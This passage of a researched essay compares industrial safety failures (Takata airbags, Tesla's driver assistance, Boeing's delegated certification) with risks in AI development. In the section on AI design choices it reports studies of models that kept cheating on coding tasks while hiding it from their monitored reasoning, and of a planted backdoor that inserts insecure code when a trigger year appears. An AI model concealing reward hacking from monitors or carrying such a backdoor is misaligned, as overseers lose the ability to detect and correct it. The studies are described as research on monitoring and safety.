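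It may be harder to hold a developer responsible when a user attacks someone. A woman has sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Most of the AI catastrophes people fear, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would also involve a user's crime. If OpenAI's argument succeeds, developers will have less reason to fear having to pay damages for such catastrophes.

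European law is clearer, because the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive also addresses two of the weaknesses of liability, though it cannot make a company pay more than it has. A court may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and people whose injuries emerge slowly can have up to 25 years to claim.

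In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would classify AI systems as products under federal law. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) calls for a legal duty of care for chatbot companies in place of voluntary commitments.

### Has an AI developer made a similar calculation?

There is no well-known case of an AI developer weighing expected deaths against the cost of a safeguard. Some developers do put numbers on harm. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition helps OpenAI decide which dangers need safeguards, but it does not compare the harm with the cost of preventing it.

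The lack of a public example from AI developers is weak evidence that none exists. Ford's memo became public only after the company had sent it to a regulator, and Ford's estimate of the savings from delay became evidence in a lawsuit. If AI developers have made similar estimates, the current court cases are one of the likelier ways they would become public.

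## Choosing a cheaper component with a slow hazard: Takata airbags

The Japanese company Takata sold carmakers an airbag part with a fault that took at least six years to become dangerous. After that, the part could explode when the airbag went off in a crash and throw pieces of steel at the people in the car. Ford's engineers, by contrast, saw the Pinto's fuel tank burst in crash tests before the car went on sale.

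American law had enlarged the market for airbags. In 1991 Congress required them for the driver and front passenger in cars built after 1 September 1997, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. After that, carmakers could not save money by leaving airbags out, but they could still buy cheaper ones. They also set their own requirements for the inflator, the device that fills the bag with gas.

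### Why the inflators exploded

An airbag inflator is a steel canister containing propellant, a chemical mixture that produces gas as it burns. In a crash, a small booster charge lights the main propellant, and the gas escapes through vents into the bag. Manufacturers press the propellant into tablets or wafers that burn from the outside in. The exposed surface area controls how fast the gas forms, and designers match that area to the vents so that the canister can withstand the pressure.

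Until the late 1990s most inflators used sodium azide, which is highly toxic. Only 40% of it turned into gas, and a driver's airbag needed about 80 grams. The main ingredient of Takata's new propellant was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. TK Holdings (2016), Takata's American subsidiary, told NHTSA that 92% of this propellant turned into gas. By those figures, about 35 grams could fill the same bag, so Takata could make inflators smaller and lighter. Production began in June 2000.

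Ammonium nitrate crystals were well known to change form at certain temperatures, including 32°C, which a parked car easily reaches. Each change alters the crystals' volume and can crack the propellant, which exposes more surface and makes it burn faster. Takata added potassium nitrate to prevent these changes. A German laboratory later found that the crystals had remained stable and that changes in their form had not caused the explosions.

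Takata's engineers knew that moisture could affect how the propellant burned, and recommended exposing it to air above 60% humidity for no more than 15 minutes during manufacture. But once the inflator was in a car, humid air could seep past its seals for years. *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, a 2016 review for NHTSA, explains that as the damp propellant warmed and cooled each day, its smaller particles merged into larger ones and left pores between them. In a crash, hot gas entered the pores and much of the propellant burned at once. The pressure rose to at least twice its normal peak, and the canister burst.

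Blomquist estimated that the least protected inflators became dangerous after 6 to 9 years in the hottest and most humid parts of the United States, and after 15 to 25 years in the coolest. The booster charge helped delay the failure because it absorbed moisture before the main propellant did.

Takata heated propellant samples to 107°C for up to 816 hours, when carmakers generally asked for 400, and found no significant change. But heat alone dries the propellant out. Tests that alternated heat with extreme cold also left it dry, because very cold air holds too little moisture to replace what the heat has removed. In terms of the testing model, extra weeks of these tests did nothing to reduce this hazard, though they made Takata more confident.

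### The offer to General Motors

The evidence that competition spread the design comes mainly from a New York Times investigation, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag* (2016). In the late 1990s Takata offered General Motors a much cheaper airbag. Linda Rink, then a scientist at Autoliv, GM's existing supplier, said GM told the company to match the design or risk losing GM's business. Autoliv's chemists studied Takata's inflator, found that it relied on ammonium nitrate, and refused to copy it.

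Takata's airbag modules were about 30% cheaper than its competitors', according to Autoblog's summary of the investigation (2016). Autoliv warned GM that the inflators might be dangerous, but GM began buying them anyway.

These recollections come from people who worked for a rival, and were published long after Takata's airbags had become notorious. Autoliv's chemists also do not seem to have predicted the slow fault. One of them described a test that ended in shrapnel, but Takata's design was then too new for years of damp to have caused this. Not every expert rejected the material, and Blomquist himself had developed an ammonium nitrate propellant for TRW, another airbag supplier.

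If the account is right, it is a clear example of the process Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which a careful company loses business to a less careful one, but it also shows that a company can refuse to follow. Autoliv has outlasted Takata, though it took about 17 years for the market to shift back in Autoliv's favour.

### The false test reports

Takata also deceived the carmakers that bought its airbags. In 2000 some of its new inflators failed the tests that carmakers required before mass production, and a few burst. Takata left these failures out of its final reports or replaced the results, and started production that summer. In 2017 it admitted to a fraud lasting from 2000 to 2015, according to JURIST's *Takata company pleads guilty to air bag fraud* (2017). Its executives kept hiding the truth about the data after airbags began injuring people.

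The tests could not have revealed the slow fault, though honest reports might still have prevented the deaths if carmakers had lost confidence in Takata and bought from someone else. Takata says it corrected the problem behind the 2000 failures within months, and that experts later found this problem had not caused the explosions on the road. Takata had an interest in saying so, but Blomquist independently found that inflators with the slow fault had passed all their acceptance tests.

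The false reports are better evidence of production pressure, because Takata began selling a product that had not yet passed. Emails obtained by the Senate committee also suggest that the company later stopped some safety audits for financial reasons.

### Recalling one batch at a time

The first known inflator explosion on the road happened in Switzerland in 2003. Takata concluded that the inflator contained too much propellant and treated the case as an anomaly. It tentatively reached the same conclusion about an explosion in 2004, after seeing only a few photographs.

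Three more inflators burst in 2007, and one carmaker began a recall in 2008. The company extended it in 2009, 2010 and 2011, while Takata blamed particular batches and an old machine that had not pressed the propellant hard enough. NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2009 and closed it in 2010. When passenger airbags began to explode too, Takata suggested that workers had switched off a device for rejecting bad propellant wafers, or had left propellant in damp air over weekends.

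Some of these explanations were partly right. Blomquist agrees that many early inflators had manufacturing faults, including propellant that was not dense enough. But those faults made the slow hazard harder to notice, because investigators already had a plausible explanation for each new explosion.

In August 2013, an inflator from outside the recalled batches exploded in Florida. By the following May, Takata suspected that long exposure to humidity was the cause. It supported replacing airbags in a few hot, humid places, but in December 2014 it refused NHTSA's request for a national recall of some driver airbags, saying the data did not justify one. It agreed to the recall in May 2015. A year later, NHTSA ordered it to recall all remaining front inflators without a drying agent, in stages lasting until the end of 2019.

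Takata had by then been selling the design for 16 years. The length of the delay largely determined the size of the recall. If a company sells five million parts a year and the first one fails after seven and a half years, more than 37 million are already in use. Until that first failure, the company's choice looks good based on both its sales and its accident record.

#### The deaths and the cars not yet repaired

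NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and counts at least 400 reported injuries. Fortune (2022) put the worldwide death toll at 32 or more in November 2022, when the US toll was 23. The five US deaths added since then bring the worldwide toll to at least 37. The recalls cover about 67 million airbags in the United States. The great majority would work properly in a crash, and NHTSA advises drivers not to disable them while they wait for a repair.

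In May 2024 more than 6.4 million American vehicles still needed new airbags, according to a count by the vehicle-history company CARFAX, reported in CollisionWeek. Carmakers often lose track of a car when its owner sells it. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, who runs a compensation fund for victims, asked every state to require the repair before renewing a car's registration, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026).

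The recalls are still growing. All the American deaths involved inflators without a drying agent, which Takata added to some later designs. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators do contain a drying agent, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). None of these inflators had exploded, but testing and computer simulations of ageing had found early signs of damage. Engineers can therefore detect a slow hazard in time once they know what to look for.

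#### Who paid

Takata agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to wire fraud and pay $1 billion, made up of a $25 million fine, $125 million for victims and $850 million for carmakers (Lienert and Shepardson, 2017, *Takata to plead guilty, pay $1 billion U.S. penalty*). Prosecutors also charged three former executives. The company filed for bankruptcy later that year, with liabilities of $9.85 billion according to bad.technology's *Takata Airbag Inflators Spray Shrapnel at Drivers*.

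The carmakers' $850 million works out at about $13 for each recalled American airbag, which covers little of the cost of a new inflator and a mechanic's time. The companies that had saved money on Takata's airbags therefore had to pay for much of the repair. The risk of this bill had not made them cautious when they chose the supplier, because nobody at these companies expected the fault. Liability was also a weaker deterrent because Takata, unlike Ford, could not pay for all the harm it had caused.

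### AI design choices that make checking harder

An AI developer would repeat Takata's mistake by making a technical choice that saves money or improves scores now but makes a later failure harder to detect. One likely example is a choice that affects the written reasoning many models produce before they answer. Developers can search this reasoning for signs of cheating or deception, although it is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer.

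In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an experiment that shows how easily a developer can spoil this record. They penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model stopped writing down most of these plans but often went on cheating without mentioning it, so the cleaner reasoning gave false reassurance, as Takata's heat tests had.

This result came from a deliberate experiment, not from competition. The researchers used it to argue that developers should avoid this kind of training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

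Competition could have more influence on whether models reason in words. In December 2024 researchers at Meta described a model that did some of its reasoning in strings of numbers, which people cannot read. On some planning problems it was more accurate than a model that reasoned in words, and it needed fewer steps. The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, an interview with Jack Rae, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini, discusses whether this approach is alarming or whether researchers could make it safe by learning to interpret a model's internal workings. Tools for interpreting them would be like Takata's drying agent, reducing the danger of an otherwise efficient design.

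If one developer gained a large advantage this way, its rivals would be in Autoliv's position. They would have to copy a method they could not properly check or risk losing customers. Developers publish little about the design of their newest models, so outsiders may not learn when or why a company makes that choice.

When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and cited competitive advantage as one of several reasons for hiding the full version. This made the model harder for outsiders to check, but not for OpenAI's own staff. The company also argued that keeping the reasoning private let it avoid training that reasoning, which made the reasoning more useful for monitoring.

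Competition may then have pushed OpenAI the other way, toward showing more of its models' reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that showed its reasoning in full, and less than three weeks later OpenAI began showing users more detail.

#### Llama 4's benchmark score

The link between competition and a misleading measurement is stronger in the case of Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd.

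Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, so this was not a falsified report like Takata's. Meta also denied training the model on test questions. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper published later that month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, but testing many variants and picking the highest score does bias the result upward. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, even if every test is run honestly.

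Companies enter such rankings to compete for users, so rivalry is a plausible motive even without internal documents. The score measured how much people liked the model's answers and had little to do with safety. Anyone could download the model and discover the difference within days. A developer that chose its best result on a safety test in the same way would be harder to catch, because users cannot easily check for a rare or hidden danger.

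#### Faults that appear after release

An AI model can also pass its tests and fail later. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023, and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers planted the fault, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such faults, or that competition makes them more likely.

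If a developer found a slow fault in a model, its ability to fix the fault would depend on how it had released the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Meta published Llama 4's weights, so it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. It would have to persuade those people to stop using their copies, and it does not know who many of them are.

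## Promising more than the system can do: Tesla's driver assistance

Unlike Takata, which hid test failures from the carmakers that bought its airbags, Tesla told drivers in manuals and on-screen warnings that they had to supervise its driver-assistance software. But it sold the software under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), and its chief executive, Elon Musk, kept predicting that the cars would soon drive themselves. Some drivers stopped watching the road, and some of them died or killed other people.

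### Why better software can cause more crashes

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Autopilot, which follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, is a Level 2 system. The version of FSD that Tesla sells to drivers also handles turns and traffic lights, but it is still Level 2.

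A Level 2 car crashes when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to correct it:

*crashes per mile = mistakes per mile × share of mistakes the driver misses*

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Improving driver-assistance software can therefore lead to more crashes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver misses one in 100, so the car crashes every 100,000 miles. A better version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver, who now rarely sees one, misses one in five. The car then crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

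A manufacturer can keep drivers alert by checking where they are looking and by switching the system off on unsuitable roads. It can also avoid suggesting that the car can drive without them.

### Tesla's promises and its rivals' limits

Tesla switched on Autopilot in October 2015. A year later it announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving (FSD) that would be substantially safer than a human driver, and it began selling FSD as an option before the software existed. It also published a video of a car driving through California, which opened with the words that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

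Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Autopilot engineer, testified in 2022 that the car in the video had followed a route mapped in advance. Drivers had intervened during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy. In 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the following year.

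General Motors set tighter limits on its Super Cruise system, introduced in 2017, than Tesla did on Autopilot. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but at first only on divided highways that GM had mapped, and a camera checked that they were facing the road. Tesla judged attention mainly by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

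In 2013 Google's self-driving project, now the company Waymo, let employees try a driver-assistance system for highways and filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, called the results "pretty scary". The project gave up on driver assistance and decided to work only on cars that would not need a driver to take over.

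Not all other carmakers were as careful as these two. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems. It rated 11 poor, including Tesla's and Ford's, and Super Cruise only marginal.

The names affected what people expected. In a 2019 survey by the same institute, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of four rival names. One of the four was Super Cruise, the only one of these systems that allowed hands-free driving. Tesla's defenders point out that pilots still supervise aircraft autopilots, but airlines train pilots to do so.

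### What investigators found

In May 2016 Joshua Brown's Tesla drove into the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing him. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation. It added that Tesla's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for so long. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers better. By February 2020 Tesla was the only one that had not replied. By then another Tesla driver had died in Florida in almost the same way.

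The NTSB can only recommend changes. NHTSA, which can order recalls, began investigating Autopilot in 2021. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 NHTSA had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, and had widened the investigation to 830,000 cars.

NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes the agency's review of 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off, another driver was at fault or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes drivers had at least five seconds to react and neither braked nor steered. NHTSA counted 13 fatal crashes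 in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

The agency blamed a mismatch in Autopilot, which took a lot of control and was easy to switch on but did little to make sure the driver was watching. The Wired article *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* reported that the agency had compared Tesla's system with its competitors' and called the company an "industry outlier". These findings show that drivers failed in a way Tesla could have foreseen, but they do not establish that Teslas on Autopilot crash more often than other cars.

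In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, almost all the Autopilot-equipped cars it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update with stronger warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

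Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. McGee told the jury he had trusted the technology too much. In August 2025 the jurors put 67% of the fault on him and 33% on Tesla. According to Insurance Journal (2026), they awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, in the first verdict by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

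Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, arguing that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that the court should at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* notes that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla for deliberate violations after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending.

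The case is unusual because the driver himself explained why he looked away. Other crashes are less clear, and a crash report that mentions Autopilot does not necessarily mean that Autopilot caused the crash. In July 2026, for example, the NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla that hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

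### Changing the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, challenged Tesla's marketing. From May 2021, Tesla's website claimed that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this then, and still could not in December 2025, when the department ruled that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). An administrative judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the department instead gave the company 60 days to change its wording.

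Electrek (2026) reported Tesla's argument that the department had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" since 2014 and 2016 respectively. That is a fair complaint about the regulator's slowness, but a weak defence of the names. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving, and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing in time to avoid a suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

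In October 2026 Tesla also renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, after Germany had called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla was seeking approval for the system across Europe at the time, but it kept the old name in the United States (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*).

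Customers who sued over the 2016 hardware claim have had less success. A US appeals court ruled in October 2026 that they could not sue as a group, because they could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. The ruling, described in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), did not decide whether the claim was false.

### Investigations and driverless service in late 2026

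NHTSA has also been investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD since October 2025. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Carrier Management (2025) wrote that the agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes. In six cases, a Tesla had driven through a red light and crashed.

Another investigation concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in which FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver too late. Tesla started work on an improvement seven months after the fatal crash, the day after reporting it to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference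 in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation, which now covers 3.2 million cars, to the stage it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

That July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks may show what the company understood about the limits of cameras. The agency also raised the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they had to intervene. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reported three further deadly crashes from partly redacted federal records.

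Tesla has meanwhile begun to remove the driver. On 3 September 2026 it started a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A petition also alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, though NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes. Passengers in a Cybercab have nothing to supervise, so they can't become inattentive drivers by trusting the software too much, but the software now has to be safe without anyone correcting its mistakes.

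### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says its system makes driving safer. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and a US average of one for every 702,000 miles. By these figures, a car on Autopilot crashes about one-ninth as often per mile as the average US car.

However, drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose Autopilot has no effect, and every car crashes once in 4 million miles on highways and once in 500,000 miles on other roads. If 95% of Autopilot miles are on highways, cars using it will crash once in about 3 million miles. If only 30% of other driving is on highways, the remaining cars will crash once in about 680,000 miles. The difference in roads alone would make Autopilot appear more than four times safer.

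The transport researcher Noah Goodall applied this correction to Tesla's earlier data in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data* (2023). Cars on Autopilot seemed to crash 43% less often than Teslas using only features such as automatic braking. After he allowed for road type, the difference shrank to 10%.

The national average is an even worse comparison. It includes older cars, and Tesla counts mainly crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, and only about 18% of police-reported crashes do. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its total mileage in each driving mode and the type of road where each low-visibility crash happened. A fair comparison would also need the mileage on each type of road.

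Even a good figure for supervised driving would measure how the software and the driver perform together, so it could not show how the software would perform alone in a Cybercab.

### How much did rivalry matter?

No public document links Tesla's claims to a competitor the way Boeing's contract with Southwest linked the 737 MAX's training target to the market. The timing is consistent with a race, since in 2016 GM bought the self-driving company Cruise and Uber began carrying passengers in test cars. But GM and Waymo were in the same race and imposed limits that Tesla did not.

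GM and Waymo may not have faced the same pressure as Tesla, though. GM made its money from ordinary cars, and Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could fund it for years without a product. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being "worth a lot of money or worth basically zero". A company that believes this expects to lose far more than GM would by looking slow. Tesla also charges drivers about $99 a month for FSD, and the pay package its shareholders approved for Musk in 2025 includes targets for FSD subscriptions and robotaxis.

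Competition for investors and customers probably encouraged Tesla's claims, but it did not force the company to leave out better driver monitoring. Musk may also have believed his own predictions, but that became a weaker excuse each year as more of them proved wrong.

#### Uber and Cruise

Drivers can rely too much on automation even when no advertisement has misled them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but kept changing how it classified her. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB blamed the driver's distraction, as well as Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency.

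GM's subsidiary Cruise ran robotaxis with no one in the driver's seat. In October 2023, one of them hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise staff played a video for regulators but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. GM had put unusually strict limits on Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system, so a company's caution with one product is poor evidence that it will be careful with another.

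### Claims and warnings about AI assistants

Most AI assistants resemble a Level 2 car, because their developers expect the user to check the work. ChatGPT, for example, displays a reminder that it can make mistakes. But the marketing can suggest that checking is unnecessary. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman compared using it to talking to a "PhD-level expert" in any subject. According to the model's system card, 11.6% of answers from its standard version, and 4.8% from the version that reasons at length, contained at least one major factual error.

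Developers have been more candid about agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files. OpenAI advertised its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as handling complex tasks from start to finish. But Altman told people not to use it yet for high-stakes tasks, and OpenAI made users watch while the agent did certain things, such as sending email. This requirement is closer to GM's camera than to Tesla's early check on the steering wheel. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before it acts. The setting that turns this off has "dangerously" in its name, whereas Tesla gave the name Full Self-Driving to a system that needed constant supervision.

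#### Do users check?

Warnings may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six practice cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, but those given the flawed advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for those given correct advice.

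In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles. Access to an AI assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 points when the researchers had made the assistant give wrong answers.

Use outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. That could be complacency, like a driver looking away after months without a mistake by the system. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have stopped approving every step and started checking at better-chosen moments.

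These studies show that over-reliance happens with AI, but not that developers' claims cause it, since people can come to trust an assistant too much just because it is usually right. There is no well-known AI equivalent of the 2019 survey on Autopilot's name.

#### Regulators and exaggerated claims

American regulators have acted against some smaller companies for overstating what their AI could do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 over its "robot lawyer", which the company had never tested to see whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general text.

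In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, a figure the state said was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. These cases concern testable claims, and a phrase such as "PhD-level expert" would be harder to prove false.

#### When someone else bears the risk

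Some Tesla drivers stopped watching the road even though they were risking their own lives. Many people who rely on AI at work risk less by not paying attention. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot, the patient suffers, and usually has no way of knowing that a chatbot was involved or what warnings its developer gave. The doctor could be sued or lose professional standing, but that is a weaker reason to pay attention than the risk of dying in a crash.

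People checking written work have more time than drivers do. A lawyer can spend an afternoon looking up the cases a chatbot has cited, while McGee had seconds to brake. Even so, courts in several countries have found invented cases in hundreds of legal filings since 2023. Judges have fined some of the lawyers, and the clients risk losing their cases.

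## Companies that certify their own products

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the regulator checks some of them afterwards. Boeing cannot deliver a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design, but in practice Boeing's own employees do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. Frontier AI developers often have even more freedom, because they write the standards they test against.

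### Why the FAA relies on Boeing's employees

The FAA has delegated some of its checks for more than 50 years, and aviation regulators in other countries do the same. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any official, and the FAA has too few staff to examine every part of a modern airliner. The FAA is meant to delegate routine items and check new or safety-critical designs itself.

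In 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Of these, 24 were engineers, including six senior engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, its own employees who act for the FAA, or more than 60 for each engineer in the FAA office.

In 2005 the FAA also changed how these representatives worked. Previously it had appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with an FAA official. Under the new system, fully introduced by 2009, the FAA authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing appointed and managed the representatives. To save the FAA time, Boeing's managers and advisers filtered the questions that reached the agency's specialists. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if the representatives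 did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check had gone.

### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The 79 included safety documents that the FAA had at first kept for itself. These documents covered MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both crashes.

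Boeing's representatives did not make up for the FAA's absence. The committee found no evidence that the representative who agreed in 2013 to play down the novelty of MCAS told the FAA about that decision. In 2016 another asked whether repeated MCAS activation was dangerous. Colleagues replied that it broke no real requirement, and the question never reached the FAA. Other representatives knew about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS or the disabled sensor alert but did not tell the FAA. No rule specifically required them to report the slow response, so a representative could follow the procedures without telling the FAA about it.

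Some representatives also felt pressure from their employer. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a decision, but its figures are hard to dismiss as an outsider's exaggeration because they came from Boeing, at the busiest stage of the MAX's certification.

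In the earlier testing model, a 1% limit on the hazard made even a hurried firm test for 18.4 weeks. But if the manufacturer's own staff, by honest mistake, measure a 10% hazard at a tenth of its true level, the product passes with almost no testing and reaches customers with a hazard of nearly 10%.

The FAA missed the danger partly because of delegation and partly because its staff did not share information with each other. Its test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful because they had taken part in flights that tested the change, but they did not tell the FAA offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing. Having more engineers might not have helped if they had not shared what they knew either.

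#### When managers overruled the specialists

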